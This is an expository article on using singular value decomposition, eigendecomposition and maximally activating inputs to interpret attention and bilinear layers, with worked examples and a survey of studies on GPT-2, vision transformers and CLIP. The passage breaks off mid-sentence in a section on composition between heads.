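# Singular value decomposition and maximally activating inputs as tools for reading attention and bilinear layers in transformers

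## Circuit matrices, singular values and maximising inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes by studying its weights and internal activity. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, much of that computation can be described by matrices. Some matrices score a pair of inputs, and others map what a component reads to what it writes. Researchers have two established tools for studying these matrices. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into pairs of directions, each pair with its own strength. The other tool is a search for maximally activating inputs, which are the inputs that produce a component's largest output. For a single matrix the two calculations are nearly the same, but the difference between them causes confusion, and explaining it takes some linear algebra.

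### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a vector, its embedding. Every layer applies a linear projection to this vector, computes something from the result, and adds its output back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls the vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's embedding plus everything earlier layers have added at that position. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use as a test case, has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

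The residual stream's 768 coordinates are arbitrary. If we rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model behaves identically, so there is little reason to expect coordinate 412 to stand for anything in particular. The singular vectors of those matrices are a better place to look for meaningful directions, because they rotate with the stream.

Attention heads move information between token positions. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, and each head adds its output to the residual stream independently of the others. A head does two separable jobs. It scores how strongly the current token (the query token) should attend to each token up to and including itself (the key tokens), and it copies information from the tokens it attends to.

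For the score, the head projects the query token's stream vector r down to 64 dimensions with a weight matrix W_Q, projects a key token's vector s down with another matrix W_K, and takes the dot product of the two results:

(W_Q r) · (W_K s) = r^T W_Q^T W_K s = r^T Ω s, where Ω = W_Q^T W_K.

The query and key weight matrices affect the attention scores only through their product Ω, the QK matrix. The model divides the scores by 8, the square root of 64, and applies softmax, which turns the scores for one query token into positive weights that add up to one. A key therefore gets a large weight only if its score is high relative to those of the other keys.

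Copying has the same two-step form. For an attended token with stream vector x, a matrix W_V projects x down to 64 dimensions and W_O projects it back to 768. Their product W_OV = W_O W_V is the OV matrix. The head writes W_OV x at the query token's position, weighted by the attention on x's token. Elhage and colleagues point out that the head's output is a linear function of its input if the attention weights are held fixed. Both Ω and W_OV are 768 by 768, but each factors through 64 dimensions, so neither has rank above 64.

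Biases and layer normalisation complicate this analysis only slightly. The projections in GPT-2 add constant offsets, or biases, which *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) handles by appending a coordinate that always equals 1 to every stream vector, making Ω one row and one column larger. Before each read, the model also applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The division gives every vector the same length before the learned scale is applied, so the later restriction to unit vectors is less artificial than it looks.

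### The bilinear layer

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token position separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An ordinary MLP multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero) to each entry, and projects the result back to the residual stream. The nonlinear function prevents linear algebra alone from describing the whole layer.

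Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, argued for studying a variant without it. A bilinear layer computes (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. It takes two linear projections of the same input and multiplies them, with no other nonlinearity. If w and v are the rows of W and V that belong to one hidden unit, that unit's output is

(w · x)(v · x) = x^T (w v^T) x.

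So each hidden unit has a matrix w v^T that scores the input against itself. The layer's output along some chosen direction is a weighted sum of hidden units, and the same weighted sum of their matrices gives one matrix B with x^T B x as the output. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this an interaction matrix, since its entry in row i and column j gives the weight on the product of input coordinates i and j. (Stacking the matrices for all outputs gives a three-way array, the bilinear tensor.)

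Because x_i x_j = x_j x_i, the output x^T B x depends on B_ij and B_ji only through their sum. We can write B as the sum of a symmetric part Q = (B + B^T)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (B − B^T)/2. Since x^T A x is a number, it equals its own transpose, x^T A^T x. But A^T = −A, so x^T A x = −x^T A x, which means it is zero. Only Q affects the output, so from here on "interaction matrix" means Q.

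### Two decompositions

SVD applies to any real matrix M, square or not, and writes it as

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …

The singular values σ_k are positive and ordered from largest to smallest. The left singular vectors u_k are orthogonal unit vectors, as are the right singular vectors v_k. The number of terms is the rank of M, which is at most 64 for an attention head in GPT-2 small. Each term takes the dot product of an input vector with v_k, multiplies it by σ_k, and scales u_k by the result. The tutorial *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares the terms to neurons, each with an input direction and an output direction, except that the terms have no nonlinearity and do not overlap.

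Keeping only the first few terms gives the closest matrix of that rank to M, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. This is the usual reason for calling the large terms the important ones. But this result depends only on the matrix, and the inputs that a model actually receives may lie mostly along directions with modest singular values.

For a QK matrix the decomposition splits the attention score itself:

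r^T Ω s = σ_1 (u_1 · r)(v_1 · s) + σ_2 (u_2 · r)(v_2 · s) + …

A term is large when the query token has a large component along u_k, the key token has a large component along v_k, and σ_k is not too small. A term can also be negative. On a given prompt, the twentieth pair may easily contribute more than the first.

SVD does not determine the singular vectors uniquely. One can flip the signs of u_k and v_k together, and when two singular values are equal, one can apply the same rotation to their left and right vectors. This matters when interpreting each vector as a fact about the model.

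A symmetric matrix such as Q also has an eigendecomposition,

Q = λ_1 e_1 e_1^T + λ_2 e_2 e_2^T + …

with perpendicular unit eigenvectors e_i and real eigenvalues λ_i, listed from the most positive to the most negative. One set of vectors now serves on both sides, and the layer's output becomes a weighted sum of squares:

x^T Q x = λ_1 (e_1 · x)² + λ_2 (e_2 · x)² + …

There are no cross terms, so an analyst can study each eigenvector separately. Because the terms are squared, x and −x give the same output. The singular values of Q are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, and a negative eigenvalue shows up in the SVD only as opposite signs on u_k and v_k. The sign matters for a bilinear layer because it separates the patterns that raise the output from those that lower it.

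### Which side reads and which side writes

From here on, vectors are columns, the score is r^T Ω s, and the OV output is W_OV x. This convention follows Elhage and colleagues, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) defines Ω the same way. The left singular vectors of Ω then belong to the query token and the right ones to the key token. A head reads along the right singular vectors of W_OV and writes along the left ones.

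Papers use different notation for the QK matrix, which can be confusing. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) writes it as W_Q W_K^T, as do Franco and Crovella before they add the biases. In both papers, W_Q and W_K have the transposed shape, so the product is the same 768 by 768 matrix with the query still on the left.

The left and right singular vectors of the OV matrix are easy to confuse because transposing the matrix swaps them. Much model code treats vectors as rows, so the head's output is x^T W_V W_O. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) uses the customary name OV for a matrix that is VO in its software library, so the right singular vectors give what a head writes. This is correct for row vectors, but in column-vector notation the right singular vectors give what the head reads.

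### Two maxima

Doubling a vector doubles the score, so finding the inputs that produce the largest score only makes sense if their length is fixed. Length one is the natural choice.

*When the unit vectors x and y can vary freely, the maximum of x^T M y is the top singular value σ_1, reached at x = u_1 and y = v_1.* Let a_k = u_k · x and b_k = v_k · y. Then x^T M y = Σ_k σ_k a_k b_k, which is at most σ_1 Σ_k |a_k||b_k|. The squares of the a_k add up to at most one, as do the squares of the b_k, so Σ_k |a_k||b_k| ≤ 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Setting x = u_1 and y = v_1 attains the bound.

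The same fact can serve as a definition of SVD. The *Six (and a half) intuitions* tutorial builds the decomposition by choosing v_1 as the unit vector that M stretches most, then v_2 as the unit vector orthogonal to v_1 that M stretches most, and so on. The right singular vectors are in this sense maximally activating inputs, each subject to being orthogonal to the earlier ones. For an OV matrix, v_1 is the unit-length input that produces the largest output, σ_1 u_1.

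Now suppose the same vector goes in on both sides. *The maximum of x^T B x over unit vectors x is the top eigenvalue of Q, the symmetric part of B, reached at its eigenvector e_1.* The antisymmetric part contributes nothing, so x^T B x equals x^T Q x, which is the sum of the λ_i (e_i · x)². For a unit vector, the squares (e_i · x)² sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the eigenvalues and cannot exceed the largest. By the same reasoning, the minimum is the most negative eigenvalue.

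The second maximum cannot exceed the first, because it comes from the same problem with an added restriction. The gap between them depends on the matrix.

### A worked example

A single hidden unit with unit vectors w = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8) has the matrix w v^T, whose rows are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). This product is already a singular value decomposition with one term, which has singular value 1, left vector w and right vector v. If the two inputs can be chosen independently, w on the left and v on the right give (w · w)(v · v) = 1, the maximum for any pair of unit vectors.

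With one shared input, the answer changes and depends on the symmetric part, which has rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0). Its eigenvalues add up to 0.6 and multiply to −0.16, so they are 0.8 and −0.2. The largest possible output is therefore 0.8, reached by the input (2, 1)/√5, or about (0.894, 0.447), which lies midway between w and v. Its dot product with each of them is about 0.894, and multiplying the two dot products gives 0.8. The eigenvalue −0.2 belongs to the perpendicular direction (1, −2)/√5, whose dot products with w and v are equal in size but positive for w and negative for v.

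The SVD of w v^T gives w and v as the top singular vectors, but in this example neither is the shared input that maximises the unit's output. Using either one on both sides gives 0.6, three quarters of the shared-input maximum. For unit vectors w and v, the symmetric part of w v^T has eigenvalues (w · v + 1)/2 and (w · v − 1)/2. The larger eigenvalue is the shared-input maximum, which equals the separate-input maximum of 1 when w and v coincide and drops to a half when they are perpendicular. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a randomly initialised unit has a shared-input maximum close to a half.

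The first theorem applies to attention because the query and key vectors come from different token positions and can differ. SVD is therefore the right decomposition for Ω, and its top pair of singular vectors is the best-matched query and key. When a token attends to itself, the two vectors are equal and the second theorem applies to that score. The second theorem always applies to a bilinear layer because both projections take the same x, so the vectors to examine are the eigenvectors of Q.

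### Three ways to find a maximising input

The two theorems give maximising inputs in closed form, without data or search. These inputs are points in the residual stream, and there may be no text that produces them. The guarantee also covers only a single matrix and excludes the computation before and after it.

A second method is to run the model over a large dataset of text or images, record how strongly the component responds to each input, and read through the top examples. These are real inputs, but the search can find only what the dataset contains. In very small models, the search can be exhaustive. For transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the embedding matrices into the QK and OV matrices, so that every entry refers to a pair of tokens, and examined the largest entries. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each resulting matrix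 has around 2.5 billion entries. Many of the largest correspond to copying, where attending to a token raises the probability that the same token comes next.

The third route is optimisation, which starts from an arbitrary input and changes it step by step in the direction that raises the component's output. This works for any component with a computable gradient, including those with no closed-form solution, but it may stop at a local maximum or drift to inputs unlike those the model receives in use. Text is harder to optimise because tokens are discrete and cannot be changed in small steps.

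SVD and maximising inputs can be used together. Davis Brown, commenting online on an early study of SVD in language models, described similar work on image classifiers. That work used SVD to choose directions in a layer, then studied them through example images and optimised ones. In VGG-16, a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection, the top singular direction tended to encode something like a fur or hair texture common to many classes, and it was systematically harder to interpret than the others. The direction with the largest singular value is evidently not always the most informative. Separate experiments have examined how far maximising inputs can mislead.

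### Features, superposition and a test task

Researchers use these tools to look for features. A feature is a direction, or a small subspace, of the residual stream that represents one concept and that the model uses. The last condition is needed because a classifier trained on a model's activations can detect information that the model itself never uses. Franco and colleagues therefore require a feature to have some functional role, as well as a consistent geometry and a consistent meaning.

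Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, which forces the features to overlap. This is a problem for SVD, whose vectors never overlap and number at most 64 per head in GPT-2 small. These vectors cannot represent every feature in the stream separately, though they might still capture the ones that a single head responds to. The main alternative, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which can hold far more directions than the stream has dimensions. SAEs are trained on activations and not on the model's weights, which Franco and colleagues suggest may be one reason for SAEs' known defects.

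Indirect object identification (IOI), a small task introduced by Wang and colleagues, recurs throughout this literature. The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit (the raw score that softmax turns into a probability) was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. But the average probability of the correct name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the same model's accuracy at roughly 80%, and reports 79.7% in its own run. The two results probably do not conflict, because the 80% looks like a measure of how often the correct name beat every other token in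 the vocabulary, which is harder than beating one other name.

To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues replaced activations along chosen paths with activations from the same sentence containing three unrelated names, and checked which replacements shrank the gap. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Duplicate token heads are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Disabling the name movers causes backup heads to take over part of their role, which makes it harder to measure a component's importance by removing it.

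Heads are usually labelled by layer and then head number. Head 9.9 is a name mover, and heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 are the S-inhibition heads. The output of head 8.10's OV matrix at the end of the sentence becomes part of r in head 9.9's score r^T Ω s.

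## Reading attention weights without data

A head's QK and OV matrices are fixed after training, and they determine its response to any stream vectors it could receive. Running the model on a dataset shows only how the head responds to the inputs in that dataset. If the dataset contains no sheet music, a head that responds to sheet music will appear inactive or get some other label. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to an earlier method that labels the heads of an image model from their activations on ImageNet.

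Decomposing weights also takes little compute. It requires no model runs or stored activations, and because a head's matrices have low rank, the decomposition can work on a 64 by 64 matrix in GPT-2 small. The singular vectors are hard to interpret, though, because each is a list of 768 numbers, and an analyst needs some way to connect it to words or images.

### Token tables and copying heads

Elhage and colleagues' token-to-token tables for one-layer models make this connection exactly, because the heads in these models read token embeddings directly (along with information about position). The embedding matrix W_E turns tokens into embeddings, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns stream vectors into logits. The entries of W_E^T Ω W_E score each pair of current and attended tokens. The entries of W_U W_OV W_E are the amounts by which attending to a given token changes the logit of each possible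 next token.

Together the tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token and the next one. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", the next token is more likely to be "nes", as in "Knesset". Some heads specialise in names that the tokeniser splits. If " Ralph" appeared earlier as one token and the current token is "R", these heads attend to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

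The tables also reveal a head's mistakes. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Its QK matrix connects "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV matrix connects "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither connects the current token to the next. An analyst can find these errors from the weights before seeing them in the model's output.

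The tables have billions of entries, so they need to be summarized. Elhage and colleagues looked for a summary that would detect copying heads, and settled on the eigenvalues of M = W_U W_OV W_E. If Mv = λv and λ is positive, attending to the weighted combination of tokens v raises the logits of that same combination. The tokens might be plural words, or several spellings of one word. Singular values would not work here because they lose the sign that separates copying from suppression. The eigenvalues are easy to compute even though M is enormous, because its nonzero eigenvalues equal those of W_V W_E W_U W_O, which is 64 by 64 for a 64-dimensional head.

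A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In the one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, and their largest table entries also indicated that they copy.

Elhage and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of copying but not as proof, because the eigenvectors of M need not be perpendicular. For example, the two-token matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average, since their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which is a token's effect on its own logit. Two other checks, the size of the diagonal entries and how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, also suggested copying in the one-layer model.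 The concept of copying is also blurry. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying the words themselves.

Even in a one-layer model, a zero entry in the tables may only mean that another head does the same job, and QK entries for different current tokens are not comparable, because softmax compares keys for one query at a time. In deeper models, a head's input also includes the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs, so a table indexed by tokens covers only part of that input. Later studies therefore decompose the matrices as they act on the residual stream.

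### Operations to fold in before the SVD

Singular vectors depend on lengths and angles, so the SVD of the raw weight matrices can differ a good deal from the SVD of what the head computes. Layer normalisation is the first thing to correct for. Write C for the matrix that subtracts the mean and G for the diagonal matrix of learned scales, or gains. Apart from the division by the standard deviation and the learned offset, the head then scores pairs with

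C G Ω G C

in place of Ω. A gain of 3 on one coordinate multiplies that coordinate's diagonal entry in the QK matrix by 9, which can easily change which singular vector comes first.

For OV matrices, Gentile and colleagues make the same correction on the input side and also remove the mean from the output, giving C W_OV G C. Every later component of their model subtracts the mean from its input, so anything a head writes along the all-ones direction is lost. They leave out normalisation's division because it changes only a vector's length. *Traveling Words* (Molina, 2023) describes the same operation geometrically. In GPT-2 small, normalised vectors lie on a sphere of radius √768 (about 27.7), which the gains stretch into an ellipsoid, and moving the gains into the matrix restores the sphere.

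Biases need more thought. With query bias b_Q and key bias b_K, the score is

r^T Ω s + r^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T W_K s + b_Q · b_K.

Molina points out that the second and fourth terms are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. The third term remains and raises the scores of certain keys whatever the query. Franco and Crovella append a constant coordinate to the stream, which puts all four terms into one matrix. The cancelled terms can then produce a large singular value that has no effect on attention. Setting b_K to zero beforehand removes exactly those two terms. The value bias doesn't cause this problem in the OV matrix, because the attention weights sum to one and the bias only adds a constant vector to the output.

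Position is a bigger obstacle in newer models. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so a head still has a single QK matrix. Many later language models use rotary position encoding, in which the head splits its query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair turns at its own speed. If R_m is the rotation at position m, a query at position m and a key at position n get the score

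(R_m W_Q r) · (R_n W_K s) = r^T W_Q^T R_{n−m} W_K s.

The matrix between r and s now depends on the distance n − m, and W_Q^T W_K is correct only for a token attending to itself.

Rotation can change the SVD of a QK matrix substantially. Suppose a head has two inner dimensions, and W_Q and W_K are both diagonal with entries 2 and 1. At distance zero, the QK matrix is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and its top pair of singular vectors matches the first coordinate with itself. At a distance that produces a quarter turn, the matrix has rows (0, −2) and (2, 0). The score for a query along the first coordinate now depends only on the key's second coordinate, and both singular values are 2, so the singular vectors are not unique. An analyst can run a separate SVD for each distance of interest. Slowly turning coordinate pairs barely change over short distances, and OV matrices contain no rotation.

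### Projecting singular vectors onto the vocabulary

Millidge and Black (2022), whose work Molina extends, proposed a simple way to read singular vectors in deeper layers. They took the SVD of a weight matrix from GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. From each singular pair they kept the vector that lives in the residual stream, which for an OV matrix was the direction the head writes. They multiplied this vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the model's final residual stream vector, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. The same steps work for MLP layers, using the singular vectors of the input weights that read from the stream and those of the output weights that write to it.

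Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In one head in layer 22, separate singular vectors produced lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another head in that layer had directions for fire, ice and rain. The opposite end of a direction often had a theme too, such as ice at the opposite end of the fire direction. The top singular vector usually had no such theme and listed only very common or very rare tokens. QK matrices gave much poorer results, which Millidge and Black attributed to attention depending more on syntax than on meaning.

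They estimated that 70–80% of the top 50 singular vectors in the later layers were highly interpretable. To check, they spent about six hours labelling 960 directions by hand, 40 for the input weights of each MLP layer. A direction passed if roughly 70–80% of the tokens in its list fitted one theme. They also had GPT-3 propose a theme for each of the first 30 directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small, medium and large, then used a second GPT-3 prompt to judge whether the theme fitted. The share of directions that passed both steps rose with depth, often from 40–50% to 80–90%.

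The two sets of labels differed on one point. In the hand labels, the share of interpretable directions was low for the first singular vector, higher in the middle and lower again further down, but in the GPT-3 labels it did not decline over the first 30. Millidge and Black call this a major inconsistency, and they warn that GPT-3 tended to produce spurious themes for meaningless lists. The percentages based on GPT-3's labels are therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

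Judging a list of top tokens by eye is a weak test. People are good at finding themes, and a dozen or so tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary of 50,000. Each token's score also depends on the length of its embedding, so a token with a long embedding may get onto the list without being especially close in direction. Molina found that the longest embeddings in GPT-2 small belong to odd tokens such as "SPONSORED" and "soDeliveryDate", and the shortest to words such as "for", "in" and "at".

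As a control, Millidge and Black applied the method to random Gaussian matrices, which gave lists with no themes. This is good evidence that the themes come from training, but it does not show that singular vectors are special. An OV matrix in GPT-2 medium writes to a 64-dimensional space, and other directions in that space might be just as readable. A closer control would use random directions from the same space. This control would matter most where singular values are nearly equal, because a small change to the matrix can then mix the corresponding vectors, as one commenter on the study pointed out.

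Millidge and Black also tested some directions by editing the model. Subtracting σ_k u_k v_k^T from a matrix deletes one singular pair and leaves the others unchanged. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the fire direction lowered that word's log-probability much more than deleting other directions did, and deleting the ice direction raised it. But a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because other layers had similar functions.

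Two commenters proposed more demanding tests. One wanted to know how the network would behave with all its uninterpretable directions removed, and then with all the interpretable ones removed. The other asked whether the readings could guide an edit with a predictable effect, such as stopping a model from producing toxic text, as measured by a classifier. A third commenter suggested sparse coding, which can find more directions than the matrix's rank.

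### What a head reads and what it writes

An OV singular pair consists of a read vector and a write vector, and a list of written tokens describes only the write vector. Molina examined both in GPT-2 small, comparing the read vectors with normalised token embeddings and the write vectors with the original embeddings. Since the sign of each pair is arbitrary, Molina chose the sign that brought the write vector closest to a token embedding. This rule is convenient, but it favours whichever sign is easier to interpret.

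In the last layer, layer 11, Molina could interpret the patterns of nine of the 12 heads. One head dealt mostly with jobs and industries: it read "Dairy" and wrote "USDA", or read "trading" and wrote "Sales". Others handled gender words, place names, people's names or punctuation, and one wrote back roughly what it read. Layer 5 had one interpretable head, and layer 0 had none. Molina also passed 100 common nouns through the OV matrices, and in layer 11 the outputs matched the themes of the singular vectors. Because both tests use the same matrices, this agreement supports the labels but is weak evidence of what the heads do on ordinary text.

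Molina had some success with QK matrices. One head in layer 0 paired a query direction close to "self", "class" and "import" with a key direction close to "Python". In layer 11, the query directions showed much the same themes as the OV matrices, but the key directions showed none.

Both GPT-2 studies found later layers easier to read, and Gentile and colleagues found the same trend in an image model. The unembedding matrix decodes the residual stream at the end of the model, but many later components transform the vectors that early layers write before they reach that point. Gentile and colleagues offer this mismatch as one of two reasons for the trend in their model. The other is that early layers tend to encode simpler features, and the study's dictionary has few names for these because it contains mostly high-level concepts. An unreadable list from layer 0 is therefore weak evidence that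 the head that produced it does less meaningful work.

Later work on language models has largely moved from vocabulary lists to decomposing attention scores on particular prompts. Researchers further developed methods for reading weights in image models.

### Query-key pairs in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. A common view is that attention groups patches from the same object. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) tested this view on 16 models from six families, first with images and then with weights.

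The images came from a set of 2,001 photographs, each showing several similar objects and one odd one out. Pan and colleagues took one patch on the odd object and one on a similar object, and measured how much attention each patch gave to the same kind of object, the other kind and the background. In most of the models, early layers attended mainly to the same kind, and deeper layers gave more attention to the other objects or the background.

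To analyze the weights, they took the SVD of each QK matrix and computed the cosine between the query vector u_k and the key vector v_k in each pair of singular vectors. A cosine near 1 means that a token with that direction attends to tokens that share it, and a cosine near 0 means that it attends to something unrelated. They then averaged the cosines, weighting each by its singular value. The average was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth, reaching zero in the middle layers of some models. This average, computed without images, followed the same broad trend as attention on real images.

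The average has a simple form. Since σ_k (u_k · v_k) is the trace of σ_k u_k v_k^T, the weighted sum of cosines is the trace of Ω, and

average cosine = trace(Ω) / (σ_1 + σ_2 + …).

The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, so this is close to the copying test of Elhage and colleagues, applied to the QK matrix instead of the OV matrix. Near-equal singular values cannot distort the result, because rotating the singular vectors changes neither the trace nor the singular values. For the same reason, the result does not show whether any individual pair is meaningful.

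But in several models, including DINO and a version of SimMIM trained to fill in missing patches, similarity rose again in the last layers. Fine-tuning SimMIM to classify images mostly removed the rise. Pan and colleagues suggest that filling in patches rewards consistency between neighbouring tokens, whereas classification rewards gathering information from different parts of a scene.

The analysis leaves out biases on the grounds that a bias does not depend on the input. The bias itself is constant, but the term b_Q^T W_K s varies from key to key. If a head attends strongly to certain patches regardless of the query, the average cosine will not reflect this.

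To interpret individual pairs, Pan and colleagues returned to images and coloured each patch by its projections onto the query and key vectors. Many pairs appeared to connect related objects, parts of one object, or an object and its background. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) relies more heavily on activations, using them to separate how much each pair responds to a patch's position from how much it responds to the patch's content. It reports that in a model trained with labels, a few pairs with large singular values accounted for most of the interaction. Pan and colleagues had assumed this when they weighted their average by singular value.

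### Concept labels and edits in CLIP

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained to place matching pictures and captions close together in a shared space. The text network can turn any phrase into a point in that space, which can then be compared with a singular vector from the image network. Gentile and colleagues used such comparisons to label 4,096 OV singular vectors in the last four of the 24 layers of an open version of CLIP (16 heads per layer and 64 vectors per head).

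Their algorithm approximates each vector as a sum of a few concepts with non-negative weights, because listing the nearest phrases works badly when no single phrase fits. For example, the nearest phrase to a direction for red apples might be just "apple". The concepts come from ConceptNet, a database of about 1.35 million concepts. At each step, the algorithm adds the concept that best matches the part of the vector not yet explained, favoring concepts similar to those already chosen, and then refits all the weights. It described the first write vector of one head in the last layer with "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. A vector in an earlier layer combined "two girls", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which suggests that it represents the number two.

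Gentile and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the coherence of each set of concepts from 1 to 5, and used the cosine between the original vector and the weighted sum to measure how much the label captured. Taking the nearest concepts gave coherent sets that reconstructed the vectors poorly. Matching without the bonus reconstructed them well but gave less coherent sets, and the full algorithm fell between the two. Since the algorithm directly rewards similar concepts, a high coherence rating means little without the reconstruction score. They also replaced the last layer's singular vectors with their reconstructions and found almost no loss of classification accuracy on several datasets.

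The method needs some data, although Gentile and colleagues describe it as data-free. Image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, so the method subtracts an average from each. The image average comes from a dataset of captioned web images, and a poor choice of images could shift every label.

The best evidence for the labels comes from an edit. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds against backgrounds that often do not match their habitats, and a classifier that relies on the background gets many of them wrong. GPT-5-mini scored each vector's concepts for their connection to backgrounds and locations, and Gentile and colleagues set the singular values of the high-scoring vectors to zero. Deleting the same number of vectors at random made the model slightly worse:

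| Edit | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random singular vectors, average of five runs | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Whole heads, chosen from activations | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Singular vectors with background labels | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This is close to the test that commenters had asked Millidge and Black for, because the labels were fixed in advance and led to an edit with a predictable and useful effect. The random control shows that deleting arbitrary vectors does not help, although it matches the edit only in the number of vectors, not in their strength or the heads they come from. Deleting whole heads did nearly as well, so most of the gain does not depend on separating the directions inside a head.

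Other edits had smaller effects. Strengthening the directions relevant to a task and weakening the rest raised accuracy from 76.5% to 77.5% on flowers, from 36.6% to 36.9% on aircraft and from 50.1% to 50.9% on textures, while random rescaling lowered all three slightly. An attempt to suppress violent and sexual content barely worked. The model was supposed to retrieve the matching safe image when given an unsafe text query. The share of queries that returned this image in the top ten rose from 29.3% to 29.5%. A version of CLIP trained for this purpose reached 46.3%, though from different starting weights. The labels may have missed many of the relevant directions, or the content may also depend on MLPs and earlier layers, which the edit did not change.

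## Tracing attention on prompts through singular vectors

Vocabulary lists made some OV matrices readable but helped little with the QK matrices of language models. Researchers have had more success running the model on a prompt and projecting the resulting stream vectors onto a head's singular vectors. Unlike a vocabulary list, a projection measures how much of a singular vector is present in the head's input, which in a deep layer may not resemble any token.

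### Which terms make up a score

The score of a query vector r on a key vector s, as shown earlier, has one term for each singular pair:

r^T Ω s = Σ_k (r^T u_k) σ_k (v_k^T s).

Of the three numbers in each term, the weights fix only σ_k. The other two depend on the prompt. Suppose a head has four singular pairs, and on some prompt the query and key have these projections:

| Pair | σ_k | r^T u_k | v_k^T s | Term |
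|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 6 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |

The score is 34.7. Pair 3 contributes 36, and the other three together contribute −1.3. Pair 1's singular value is more than three times as large as pair 3's, but it contributes little here because neither token has much of a component along its singular vectors. An analyst who studied only the top pair would miss why this head attends to this key.

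Franco and Crovella decomposed the scores of GPT-2 small's heads in this way on 256 IOI prompts. They treated the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and called the remaining terms the signal. In the example, pair 3 is the signal and the other pairs are noise. When a head was "firing", meaning it put more than half of its attention on one key, the signal usually had 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. The signal was also small on 256 excerpts from the Pile, a general text collection, so the pattern is not specific to IOI.

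The small count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule cancels positive terms against negative ones. If the terms are 5, 5, 5, −5, −5, −5 and 1, the score is their sum, 1, and the signal is a single 5, although five other terms are just as large in absolute value.

The identity of the selected pairs is better evidence. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, used the same six or so pairs across prompts. On one prompt, these pairs accounted for nearly all of a score of 28.1, and the key received about 83% of the head's attention. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly used one pair. Head 3.0, which detects duplicate tokens, used many, as expected of a head that must compare two tokens in every respect. When these heads were not firing, a few pairs again accounted for the score, but entirely different ones.

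Franco and Crovella also examined what head 9.9, a name mover, responds to in its keys. They took the 12 singular vector pairs that appeared in at least 100 firings and measured the length of each token's projection onto the key-side vectors. Names had clearly longer projections than other words. They explain this by proposing that training aligns singular vectors with the features a head has to match. Testing this explanation would require a comparison with other bases.

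### Channels between heads

A score shows what a head responds to, but not which earlier component wrote it. Merullo and colleagues looked for these connections in the weights of GPT-2 small and Pythia 160M, another small language model. They started from the composition score, a measure from Elhage and colleagues of how much one matrix reads of what another writes. If an earlier head writes W_OV x into the query of a later head, the later head's score contains x^T W_OV^T Ω s, so the measure is

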